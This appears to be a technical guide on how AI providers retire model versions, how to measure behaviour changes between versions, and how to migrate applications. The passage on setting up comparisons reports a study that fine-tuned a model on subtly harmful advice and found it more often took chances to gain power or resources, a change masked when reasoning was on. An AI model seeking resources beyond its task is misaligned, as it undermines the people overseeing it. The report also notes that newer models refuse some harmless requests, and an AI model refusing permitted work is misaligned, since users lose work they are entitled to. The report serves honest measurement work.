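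DeepSeek also changes the models behind its current names. It updated deepseek-v4-pro in August 2026 and deepseek-flash in October. One way to get a fixed version is to use another host. Microsoft, which sells many companies' models through its Foundry service, listed V3-0324 as a separate model in June 2026, with a retirement date in July, almost eleven months after DeepSeek had stopped using it for deepseek-chat.

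### When changed behaviour counts as compatible

Software companies usually distinguish breaking changes, which require customers to alter their code, from compatible ones. OpenAI tries to avoid breaking changes within a major version of its API. For example, it treats a new field in a response as compatible, because a well-written program ignores fields it doesn't recognise.

Changes in what the model writes do not fit this scheme well. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, prompting behaviour between snapshots "is subject to change", and the best way to keep it consistent is to pin a version and run evaluations. Earlier, OpenAI explicitly listed changed prompting behaviour between snapshots among "backwards-compatible (non-breaking) changes", giving the example of a customer moving from one GPT-4o snapshot to another. This list appears in a December 2024 copy of OpenAI's *Backward compatibility*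 on another company's documentation site.

OpenAI has a point, since no company could improve a model while promising that every prompt would keep its old effect. But in an application built on prompts, developers use prompts to control much of the behaviour they would otherwise control with code, so a customer who reviews only the changes that a provider labels as breaking will miss the ones most likely to cause trouble. The current wording is better because people who read it will at least expect a difference.

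### From release to shutdown

A provider first offers a model without an end date, then announces one, and requests fail after that date. Providers use "deprecated" for different stages. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a deprecated model still works but has an end date. At Microsoft, it is a model that new customers can no longer get. But anyone writing a program to watch for retirements needs to know that Microsoft's API returns "Deprecated" for models that have already been retired.

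Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It gave about six months for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but only 60 to 62 days in each of its six announcements from December 2025 to November 2026.

Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, which can give customers more time to plan than the 60 days' notice alone. For the Fable models, that date is exactly a year after release, so a customer who adopts one at launch can plan on about a year of use. Once the date passes, customers have only the 60 days' notice to rely on. This is now the case for Haiku 4.5, which passed its earliest date on 15 October 2026 and is still active.

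OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants such as the Codex coding models. Previews may get only about two weeks. OpenAI can retire models sooner if safety or compliance requires it.

The rules on notice can change between a model's release and its retirement. In June 2026, OpenAI gave older image models about six months' notice. A copy of its *Deprecations* page from 3 August does not include image models in the group that gets three months' notice. OpenAI gave gpt-image-2 three months' notice on 10 November, and by 18 November the page included image models in that group.

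Google's notice periods vary more. It announced the retirement of gemini-2.0-flash 103 days ahead, but on 15 June 2026 it announced in its Gemini API changelog that three Veo video models, none of them previews, would be retired in 15 days. The documentation for Google Cloud, a different Google service, had listed the same retirement date in May, so customers who checked there could have known earlier.

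### GPT-4o and the six-month rule

On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini version of each from the API on 14 January 2027, 92 days later. OpenAI's documentation called for six months' notice, which would have kept the models running until at least 14 April. That rule was in the documentation in both August and November, so a change of policy does not explain the shorter notice.

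The three-month category doesn't seem to fit these models. OpenAI's examples of specialised variants are chat, Codex and deep research models, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are general models. OpenAI had also given closely related models the full notice period. In April it announced the retirement of GPT-4.1 nano and the first GPT-4o snapshot 184 days ahead.

By giving a shorter period, OpenAI broke its own rule, unless it has a safety or compliance reason that it has not published. Its notice gives no reason, as Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out six days later. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February, but that gave API customers little warning, because the January announcement of the removal told them that nothing was changing in the API "at this time" (OpenAI, 2026).

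The dates had not changed as of 4 December, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026). Customers have to finish their testing over Christmas and New Year, when many of the people who could fix a problem are away.

OpenAI sometimes gives more notice than its policy requires. On 1 October it gave six months' notice for gpt-5.3-codex, which it lists as an example of a model for which the minimum is three.

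### How long a snapshot lasts

The official tables give enough dates to calculate lifetimes. Here each lifetime runs from the date in the snapshot's name to its retirement, and the notice runs from the announcement:

| Snapshot | Retirement | Lifetime in days | Notice in days |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 January 2027 | 891 | 92 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 14 January 2027 | 640 | 92 |
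| o3-2025-04-16 | 11 December 2026 | 604 | 183 |
| gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 | 1 April 2027 | 504 | 182 |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 December 2026 | 491 | 183 |
| gpt-5.4-nano-2026-03-17 | 1 April 2027 | 380 | 182 |
| claude-3-haiku-20240307 | 20 April 2026 | 774 | 60 |
| claude-3-opus-20240229 | 5 January 2026 | 676 | 189 |
| claude-opus-4-5-20251101 | 22 January 2027 | 447 | 60 |
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | 30 November 2026 | 427 | 61 |
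| claude-opus-4-1-20250805 | 5 August 2026 | 365 | 61 |

The date in a name is not always the release date, so some of these lifetimes may be a few weeks too long. Haiku 4.5 has 1 October 2025 in its name, for instance, but its earliest retirement date suggests that Anthropic released it on 15 October.

Several models from 2024 lasted about two years or more, though Anthropic retired the October 2024 snapshot of Claude Sonnet 3.5 after 371 days. Most of the later models in the table last between 12 and 17 months, so a team that starts building on a new snapshot today would be wise to plan to replace it in about a year.

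Users have only part of a model's lifetime to move to its replacement, and the recommended replacement may change during that time. OpenAI announced the end of GPT-5 in June 2026. In August it recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement, and by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A team that started early may therefore have tested a model that OpenAI no longer recommends. Microsoft says this is why it names a replacement only 90 to 120 days before a retirement.

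### One model, several end dates

A retirement date applies to a particular service. GPT-4.1 has at least five:

| Where customers use GPT-4.1 | End date |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot | 1 June 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | 14 October 2026 |
| OpenAI's API | 14 January 2027 |
| Microsoft's cloud for US government customers | 14 October 2027 |

The notice period also varied. ChatGPT users had 15 days, and users of Copilot, a coding assistant, had 25 days from the publication of GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026). The Foundry date comes from Microsoft's June schedule and may have changed since. Microsoft keeps the model available to government customers for a year longer.

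When Microsoft launches a model, it normally schedules retirement for 18 months later and closes the model to new customers after 12 months. Some models are scheduled to retire sooner. In the June schedule, GPT-5.2 was due to retire on 12 December 2026, about two months before GPT-5 and five months before GPT-5.1, although both are older.

Microsoft calls a customer's running copy of a model a deployment, and it automatically upgrades most standard deployments when their model retires. On 31 March 2026 it moved customers using either of two GPT-4o versions on one deployment type to GPT-5.1. OpenAI itself will serve one of those versions, the August 2024 snapshot, for nine months after that date. GPT-5.1 was not available on that deployment type before the upgrade, so customers who wanted to try it first had to use another type.

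Customers can choose between three upgrade settings: move as soon as Microsoft sets a new default version, move only when the current version expires, or never move, in which case the deployment stops working at that point. Customers who reserve capacity have to migrate their deployments themselves. Customers using preview versions cannot stay on the old version. Microsoft does not extend retirement dates on request.

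Amazon's cloud division, AWS, never migrates customers to another model automatically. After a model's end of life, requests to it fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's provider. A slide deck by quiver (2025) shows a request for Claude 2.1 returning the error "This model version has reached the end of its life."

AWS gives more warning than Anthropic for the same models. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, models launched before 7 September 2026 stay on its Bedrock service for at least 12 months. AWS's *模型生命周期*, a Chinese translation of its lifecycle page, says they spend at least the last six months in a "Legacy" state, when new customers cannot use them and existing customers may lose access after a long period without use. For later models, AWS's *Model lifecycle* refers customers to each model's card. AWS's *Claude Sonnet 5* gives the same earliest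 end date as Anthropic, 30 June 2027, but a Legacy period of at least six months, whereas Anthropic gives 60 days' notice.

A company can retire the same model on different dates on different services. Google shut down text-embedding-004, a model that turns text into numbers for search, on its Gemini API in January 2026. Google Cloud will keep it available until April 2027, according to its May schedule.

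It can also be unclear whether the developer's or the cloud platform's retirement date applies. Microsoft's June schedule listed 19 October 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Opus 4.1 on Foundry, but Anthropic states on its page that its dates apply there, and it retired the model on 5 August. A customer who relied on the June schedule could have switched models about eleven weeks too late.

### When the base of a fine-tuned model retires

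Some customers have paid to fine-tune a model on their own examples. The provider runs the fine-tuned model, so the customer usually has the examples but not the weights. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model when it shuts down the base model, so customers who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with OpenAI will lose their versions on 14 January 2027. Microsoft's schedule lets customers run their fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 until 14 October 2027, a year after the base model retires on Foundry.

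OpenAI used to give customers more time with fine-tuned models. According to a post in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on its developer forum, OpenAI shut down a GPT-3.5 snapshot in September 2024 but let customers use fine-tuned versions of it until October 2026.

Retraining on a newer OpenAI model is becoming impossible for most of these customers. In May 2026 the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027, eight days before GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down. Customers can use their training examples to write better prompts or to train another company's model, but neither will reproduce the model they had. One developer in the thread objected that many people had spent a disproportionate amount of time on their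 fine-tuned models.

### Pinned name or alias

When a provider retires a pinned snapshot, requests for it usually fail with an error such as 404 ("not found") or, at Microsoft, 410 ("gone"). Requests keep working if the provider instead points an alias to a different model version, and only the answers change.

Suppose an application makes 10,000 requests a day and a new version breaks 6% of cases and fixes 9%, as in the invented test set from the first section. If the alias moves to the new version, 600 answers a day will be newly wrong and 900 newly right. If nobody notices for 30 days, the customer will have received 18,000 newly wrong answers, all without an error message. If the team had instead pinned the old version and forgotten its retirement date, every request would fail from that date, but somebody would probably notice within the hour, after about 400 failures.

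The alias is still the better choice in this example if a newly wrong answer does as much harm as a newly right one does good. That may be roughly true of a tool that suggests titles for blog posts, but probably not of software that reads invoices and sends payments, where a wrong amount can cost far more than an error that sends the invoice to a person. Such software should use a pinned name, and so should any application whose output another program has to read.

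An alias doesn't remove the risk of an outage, because providers retire aliases too. OpenAI lists gpt-5 for shutdown together with its dated snapshot, Anthropic retired claude-sonnet-4-5 along with the snapshot it pointed to, and DeepSeek set an end date for deepseek-chat. An alias tied to one generation of models can switch to a different version without an error and later stop working.

Pinning a model version only helps if someone tracks its retirement date. OpenAI's API can return a shutdown date for each model, and Microsoft and AWS also provide lifecycle data, so a short program could check daily and warn the team months ahead. This is more reliable than email. In the *Deprecation notice* thread, developers found that OpenAI's April 2026 list included the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the snapshot it pointed to, and also included a model that was already shut down. According to a correction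 in the thread, OpenAI's message had also wrongly included an embedding model.

For most businesses, it is sensible to use a pinned model name in the live application and regularly test the newest version alongside it. Microsoft's option to upgrade only when the current version expires is a reasonable safeguard for a service that must not go down, provided the team has already tested the replacement. If a wrong answer would do more harm than an outage, it is safer to let the deployment stop at expiry.

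### The case for longer support

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. A large model takes up memory on expensive chips even when few people are using it, so ten old models with little traffic can occupy machines that one popular model would keep busy. The company acknowledges that retirement has drawbacks, including forced migrations and the loss of models that researchers still need, and it has promised to preserve the weights.

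OpenAI has given other reasons. In September 2025 it cited declining use, and in April 2026 it said it wanted to improve reliability and make choosing a model easier for developers. Both companies also describe newer models as safer, which is a fair argument against offering old ones indefinitely.

The argument about choice is weak because a provider can spare newcomers a long list of old models by closing those models to new customers, as Microsoft and AWS do, while keeping them available to customers who already depend on them. One developer in the thread called OpenAI's explanation "simply not a good enough reason". Another said that, because of the list, they would turn to Mistral, Chinese or open-source models before fine-tuning with OpenAI again.

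*How can OpenAI balance rapid innovation with API stability guarantees?*, a post on the same forum, asks for long-term support versions with guaranteed timelines. Customers could pay for the extra capacity, which would address the main objection, cost. In some cases, OpenAI already offers dedicated capacity through its sales team after a model is shut down, but this is little help to a small developer. Demand can also change a provider's plans. DeepSeek kept V4-Pro running after 14 September 2026 because users asked for it.

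An easier reform would be for every provider to publish each model's earliest retirement date at launch and keep to its own notice period. Anthropic and Microsoft already largely do the first of these. Customers could then compare support periods before building on a model, as they compare prices.

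## How to measure the difference between two versions

A customer whose model is about to be retired needs to know what the replacement will do differently. The best-known attempt to measure such a difference is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), and it led to a dispute in which both sides were partly right. The paper compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Chen, Zaharia and Zou sent each snapshot the same prompts through the API, using the default system prompt and a low temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token.

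The revised paper covers eight tasks. These are the results for six of them:

| Task | Cases | What the score counts | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 1,000 | Correct answers | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers" | 500 | Correct answers | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions | 100 | Direct answers | 21.0% to 5.0% | 2.0% to 8.0% |
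| Opinion survey | 1,506 | Questions answered | 97.6% to 22.1% | Up 2 points |
| Easy programming problems | 50 | Output that ran and passed as written | 52.0% to 10.0% | 22.0% to 2.0% |
| Visual puzzles | 467 | Exact solutions | Up about 2 points | Up about 2 points |

(A number is "happy" if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, again and again, eventually gives 1.)

GPT-4's score also fell from 86.6% to 82.4% on a US medical licensing exam. On questions that required several Wikipedia searches, its score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, apparently in part because the search software could not read the format of the March version's answers. GPT-3.5's scores often moved in the opposite direction. Both models changed a lot in three months, but there was no general decline.

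### A test made only of primes

The first draft of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, from July 2023, reported that GPT-4's accuracy on a prime number test fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, but the test was flawed because all 500 numbers in it were prime. Journalists picked up the result, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* opens with it.

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) ran the missing half of the test, using 500 composite numbers (numbers with divisors other than 1 and themselves). Their newsletter post, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology), reports that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". A test that uses only primes would therefore give the March version a nearly perfect score and the June version a score near zero, even if neither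 version checks for divisors.

Chen and colleagues responded with a revised paper in October 2023. The revision cites the critics and adds 500 composite numbers to the test, so a model that always gives the same answer now scores 50%. The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of all the numbers composite. It was therefore right on 99.8% of the composites and 2.4% of the primes, the same share of primes as in the first draft. If the March version was still right on 97.6% of the primes, as in the first draft, it must have been right on about 70% of the composites.

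That is much better than the critics found, probably because the two tests used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where more than half of composites are even. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to stop the models from using shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Only about 5% of the composites in that range have no such factor. The March version seems to have recognised easy composites and guessed "prime" for harder numbers, which fits both sets of results.

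Even the balanced score depends on the mix of cases. Only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so a random sample would have favoured the June version:

| Numbers in the test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Half primes, half composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Random whole numbers (estimate) | about 73% | about 89% |

The same two snapshots can show a collapse, a large drop or a clear improvement. Even with a score of 89%, the model is no use for detecting primes, because it almost always answers "composite". Separate scores for primes and composites would have made this obvious.

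### Working code that failed the test

For the programming test, Chen and colleagues asked for "the code only" and sent each response straight to the automatic checker of LeetCode, a website with practice problems. The June version of GPT-4 put its code inside formatting marks that chat apps use to display code neatly, and the checker rejected these responses. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first draft had not looked at whether the code itself was correct, so it penalized the model for formatting meant to be helpful.

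The revised paper reports both scores. With the output exactly as written, GPT-4 solved 26 of the 50 problems in March and 5 in June. With the extra text removed, GPT-4 went from 26 to 35 and GPT-3.5 from 23 to 24. The cleaned-up scores give no sign that GPT-4 got worse at programming, but 50 problems are too few to be sure that it improved (treating the two scores as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.06).

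Chen and colleagues still count the formatting as a fault because the prompt had ruled it out, which is fair if a program runs the output directly. A smaller change had a larger effect when they asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets, using the abstracts of 200 research papers. The share of answers in the requested form fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June version used the brackets but capitalised the answer. A customer whose software looked for an exact match would have lost almost every answer, though one whose software ignored capitals might have noticed nothing.

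### Lost capability and changed behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). A model may have an ability and not show it. This is easy to see in the code test, where removing a few characters restores the right answers.

The prime test is harder to classify. Chen and colleagues told the models to think step by step. The March version of GPT-4 did so, writing 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four, enough for a bare yes or no. Without the instruction, the March version's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 59.6%, while the June version's barely changed, from 51.1% to 51.0%. The gap between the versions is therefore about three quarters smaller when neither works through the steps.

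This looks mostly like changed behaviour. In a later talk, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that slightly different prompts would bring out the ability, which is plausible. But the March version may not have had much ability to lose. They pointed out in July that it often listed the divisors to try and then gave a conclusion without dividing by any of them.

To tell a change in behaviour from a loss of ability, a team can try several other prompts on the new version, add examples of good answers, or clean up the format of its answers before scoring. If the old score returns, the behaviour changed and the ability is still there. If it doesn't, the model may have lost the ability, though another prompt might still work. The critics expected abilities to stay much the same because companies never repeat pretraining on a released model. That assumption was reasonable for two snapshots three months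 apart in 2023, but it is weaker now that a new version may have had continued pretraining or be built on a different base model.

Changed behaviour and lost ability can both stop a user's work from succeeding, even though in the first case the model can still do the task. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting weaker, but also asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months in undocumented ways. The distinction matters because a better prompt may repair changed behaviour, whereas a lost ability may mean keeping the old version for as long as possible or choosing another model.

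### Setting up the comparison

A sound comparison starts with the same prompts and settings on both versions, including the system prompt, tools, temperature and limit on output length. Some models can also reason before answering, and this setting can hide a change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful, and measured how often the model turned down chances to gain more resources or power than its task needed. Its rate was 30.4 percentage points lower than that of a copy trained only on correct advice when reasoning was off, but 1.2 points lower, which is within the noise, when reasoning was on. Kaplan caused this change deliberately, so its size doesn't show how much ordinary updates change behaviour. But a team that tests with reasoning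 on and switches it off in its product to save money could miss such a change.

Testing both versions with the same unchanged prompt shows what will happen if a customer changes only the model name. This test may understate how well the new version can perform, so it makes sense to run a separate comparison with a prompt adapted to it. If a team tests only the old version with the old prompt and the new version with a new prompt, it can't tell whether the model or the prompt caused the difference.

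The test cases should include enough examples of each correct answer. If an application decides whether to approve refunds, the test set needs plenty of requests to approve and plenty to refuse, with a separate score for each group. The team can then weight the scores by how often each kind of request occurs in its own work.

Correctness, format, refusals and length also need separate scores. The correctness score measures whether the answer is right after harmless formatting is removed, and the format score measures whether the customer's software can read the output as it arrives. In the opinion survey, GPT-4 went from answering nearly every question to answering fewer than a quarter, and a test that counted refusals as wrong answers would have recorded this as a drop in correctness. Length can matter even when the decision to answer or refuse stays the same. GPT-4's average reply to the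 sensitive questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, because it refused more often and explained its refusals less.

Each version also needs a comparison with itself, to measure how often its answers change by chance. Between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, 27% of answers to the opinion survey changed. Only 2.8% changed between two runs of the March version, and 7.0% between two runs of the June version, so chance explains only a small part of the 27%.

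Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove the need for a baseline. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated identical prompts to gpt-4o-mini at that setting, and the number of different responses was 24% of the number of runs. This small study compared only wording, so many differences may have been harmless.

It is best to alternate between tests of the two versions over the same few days. When Kaplan tested the unmodified Qwen model on a later server, it scored 2.8 points lower than on the first, a little more than chance would easily explain. Most of the gap disappeared when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position. A team that tested the old version in March and the new one in June might have attributed such a gap to the update.

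### Testing the average gain

In the invented set of 500 cases from the first section, the new version fixed 45 cases and broke 30. The other 425 had the same result on both versions, so they don't help to decide which is more accurate. If the versions were equally accurate, each of the 75 changed cases would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, measures how uneven the split is:

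**(45 − 30)² / (45 + 30) = 225 / 75 = 3.0**

A value of 3.0 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, meaning that two equally accurate versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time (an exact calculation gives about 11%). The three-point gain is therefore not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 6.4.

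The test is sensitive because it compares both versions on the same cases. If a team compared 80% with 83% as though they came from two separate sets of 500, the p-value would be about 0.22. Even with pairing, 500 cases is a rather small set. If an update really fixes 9% of cases and breaks 6%, a team needs about 1,300 cases to have an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05.

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that nothing changed. For each finding of "no difference", Kaplan states how large a change is still plausible. One comparison gave a drop of 1.2 points with a 90% interval from −2.9 to +0.9, which is good evidence against a drop of 5 points. Another gave a drop of 4.7 points with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3. Both intervals include zero, but the second isn't reassuring because it also includes a drop of 9 points. Kaplan also asked each question in six different wordings and counted the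 six as one unit, because their answers tend to change together. A team that counts 100 rewordings as 100 independent cases will be too confident in its result.

### Finding out which cases broke

McNemar's test compares only the average accuracy of the two versions. A team can be unsure whether the new version is more accurate and still have 30 failures to explain, some of which may be due to chance.

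Suppose a second run of the old version on the same 500 cases gets 10 wrong that the first run got right, and 10 right that the first run got wrong. One would then expect about 10 of the 30 negative flips even without an update, and about 20 need another explanation. To tell them apart, the team can run the 30 cases ten more times on each version, which takes only 600 requests. A case that drops from ten right answers to one has clearly broken, but a drop from ten to seven could be chance, with a p-value of about 0.21.

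The original runs should not count towards these totals. The team picked the 30 cases because the old version passed them once and the new version failed them once, so they will include some lucky passes and unlucky failures. A regression test built only from the old version's successes has the same bias, and the old version would probably fail a few of them on a second attempt.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, used repeated runs on a larger scale. Four small open-weight models answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each, at a temperature of 0.7. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. For Qwen, accuracy rose by more than Cacioli's allowance for noise on 15.3% of the questions and fell on 12.7%. For Llama, it rose on 11.0% and fell on 10.3%. Llama's accuracy fell in physics and rose in economics, law and psychology,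 while Qwen's fell in law and rose in the other three subjects.

However, Cacioli's allowance for noise is too small for questions of medium difficulty. It treats a change of two right answers in ten as reliable, but if an unchanged model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, two batches of ten will differ by two or more about half the time. The main finding still holds under a stricter standard. Among the Qwen questions that Cacioli counted as changed, 84% changed by at least four right answers in ten, and the typical change was nine in ten. That 84% makes up nearly a quarter of the 2,000 questions.

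For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared the repeated runs with a single run at temperature 0. The single run missed 42% of the changes that the repeated runs found, and 25% of the changes it showed were noise by Cacioli's standard. Because that standard is lenient, the 42% is probably too high and the 25% too low. A single run is a reasonable first screen but a poor basis for deciding that a particular case has broken.

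### Comparisons of later releases

Researchers have since compared many more releases, though often without same-version baselines for individual cases. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied how language models grade, from 0 to 3, how well a passage answers a query, a task search researchers now often give them. They kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model, using successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. One prompt asked for a grade directly. The other used a rubric, in which the model rated how well the passage answered a list of smaller questions and the grade was derived from those ratings.

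Newer versions were not consistently better. The move from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini shows how much the verdict depends on the prompt and the measure. These are the results on queries from 2020, for which people had already graded the passages:

| Prompt | Measure | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Direct | Same grade as the human | 60.26% | 38.71% |
| Direct | Correlation with human grades | 0.550 | 0.544 |
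| Rubric | Same grade as the human | 50.40% | 51.44% |
| Rubric | Correlation with human grades | 0.472 | 0.424 |

With the direct prompt, exact agreement fell sharply while the correlation hardly changed. GPT-5 mini was apparently about as good at telling better passages from worse ones, but it gave different grades. This resembles the prime test, where much of the apparent loss came from a changed default. A team that only ranks passages might hardly notice the difference, while one that discards everything below grade 2 could get very different results.

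Yu and colleagues also counted negative flips, but they misdescribe the 28.0% loss in this update as a share of GPT-4o mini's correct judgments. GPT-4o mini was right on about 58% of the cases over both years of queries, so losing 28% of its correct judgments could lower accuracy by at most about 16 points, yet accuracy fell by about 21. The figure makes sense as a share of all cases, which means that GPT-5 mini lost nearly half of its predecessor's correct judgments. Any report of negative flips should state which total it uses. Sheng and Lu, for instance, divide by the number of cases that the old version got right.

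The smallest loss that Yu and colleagues highlight was 2.3%, between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, two of four versions that Google released within three and a half months. Frequent small updates may therefore be easier to adapt to than rare large ones. But some of the 2.3% may be noise. The researchers checked their Gemini results with three repeated runs and reported that the averages were stable to within about 0.1 points, but they did not report how many individual grades changed between runs.

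Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new reasoning to find out why newer versions of Gemini made errors on judgments that older versions had got right, and they checked 50 of its explanations by hand. With the rubric, a third of these errors came from a stricter threshold, with the newer version giving slightly relevant passages a grade of 0. In another 18%, the newer version's reasoning was sound but its final grade contradicted it. Neither pattern suggests that the model had stopped understanding the text, although the comparison may be biased because Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to the same model family.

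Sheng and Lu compared the old and new versions in five updates of small open-weight models. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points, but on HumanEval, a programming test, each new version failed 10 to 17 problems that the old version had solved. The old versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems. These counts come from one run per model.

A model's safety and values can also shift between releases. *The Moving Target* (2026) tested three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on five benchmarks of trustworthiness. Each benchmark used three wordings of the prompt, for a total of 180 evaluations and 36,000 individual decisions. The average change from one generation to the next was well above what the study's no-change baseline predicted. The paper recommends attaching a trust score to a specific version and date, and measuring again when a materially new version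 appears.

The evidence on moral values is less settled. Naser (2026) traced changes in these values across released editions of 14 models. Kaplan lists this among several studies of changing behaviour that do not state how small a difference they could detect. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, gave short moral scenarios to models on six platforms and found stable profiles, with a few exceptions. The two results may not conflict. A test can miss a gradual shift that a more sensitive one would detect, and a sensitive test can mistake noise for a shift if it has no same-version baseline.

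## How to move an application to a new version

To move an application to a new version, a team usually starts by finding everything that uses the old model. It then builds a test set from real requests, runs both versions on it, reads the cases that broke, and revises the prompts. Next, it gives the new version a small share of live traffic before switching fully, and it keeps the old version available until the provider retires it.

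The change in the code may be a single line, but OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* warns developers against "a blind model-string replacement" because answers, speed and cost can also change. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, told its customers that GPT-5.6 had no breaking changes and that they could swap the name "and stop there", meaning that existing requests would keep working. Customers who call OpenAI directly, however, can get outright errors. Through Chat Completions, the older of OpenAI's two main interfaces, GPT-5.6 can call functions in the customer's software only with reasoning switched off, and reasoning is on by default.

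### Finding everything that uses the old model

A first step is to search the code for the model's name, which may also appear in environment variables, deployment settings, price tables, lists of permitted models and the menu from which users pick a model. For each use, OpenAI recommends recording the interface, the prompt, the tools, the reasoning setting and any program that reads the output. Billing data can reveal uses that the search misses. Anthropic, for example, lets customers export their usage by API key and model, which will show calls from a forgotten script. An export that covers only the last month can miss a job that runs once a quarter, so a longer period is better.

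The team then decides what to do with each use of the old model. Some need only a new model name, and some need changes to the request or the prompt. Others should stay as they are, such as saved results that later tests use for comparison.

The choice of replacement depends on what the old model was used for. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, and OpenAI suggests starting with Sol to replace a flagship model, Terra to replace a "mini" and Luna to replace a "nano". OpenAI now recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and describes it as the fastest and most cost-effective model in the GPT-6 family. A team that used GPT-4o for its hardest work should probably test a larger model as well.

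Settings that a request leaves unspecified can matter as much as the model. If a request didn't specify a reasoning level, GPT-5.4 commonly answered without reasoning, but GPT-5.6 uses a medium level, which makes the same request slower and more expensive. OpenAI advises developers to find out the old default and keep it for the first comparison before trying other levels.

### What commonly breaks

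Migration guides are a good source of test ideas because they describe some of the changes that the provider knows can break existing applications. The examples below come from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*.

| What changed | Example | What the customer sees |
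|---|---|---|
| Removed settings | Sonnet 5.5 rejects a custom temperature | An error |
| | Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores a custom temperature | Nothing |
| Tool calls | Sonnet 5.5 rejects requests that force a tool call | An error |
| | GPT-6 Astra calls tools only through the newer Responses API | Code that needs rewriting |
| Output format | Sonnet 5.5 may return a block of reasoning before its answer | A crash, if the code reads only the first block |
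| | GPT-6 Astra tends to use lists and tables | Answers that look different |
| Refusals | Sonnet 5.5 declines in more categories than Sonnet 5 | A response marked "refusal" |
| Token counts | The same text makes about 30% more tokens on Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 4.6 | A changed bill, or answers cut short by an old length limit |
| Conversation history | Fable 5.2 checks for edits to earlier messages | An error, if the program also sends back the old reasoning |

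The first test run will show changes that cause errors, but other changes are harder to notice. For example, a team that had set a low temperature to keep its answers consistent would get an error from Sonnet 5.5 but no warning from Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Developers had come to depend on some of the removed features as workarounds. They could begin the model's answer themselves, for example with an opening bracket, so that the model would continue in JSON. Sonnet 5.5 rejects this, and Anthropic recommends structured outputs instead, which hold the answer to a set format. Forced tool calls have no exact substitute. Developers can ask for the call in the prompt, but the model may still answer without making it, so the code needs to handle that case.

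The application also needs to handle refusals. When Sonnet 5.5 declines a request, Anthropic can in some cases automatically retry it on the older Sonnet 5. These cases include requests flagged for cybersecurity, but not those flagged for biology. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work can trigger one of the categories.

A provider's one-line description of an upgrade is a poor guide to whether existing code will still work. Anthropic calls the move from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 "mostly drop-in", as it did the previous one, but lists four changes that can break code. It also called Opus 5 a "drop-in upgrade" for Opus 4.8, although that upgrade had two breaking changes.

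### Building a test set from real requests

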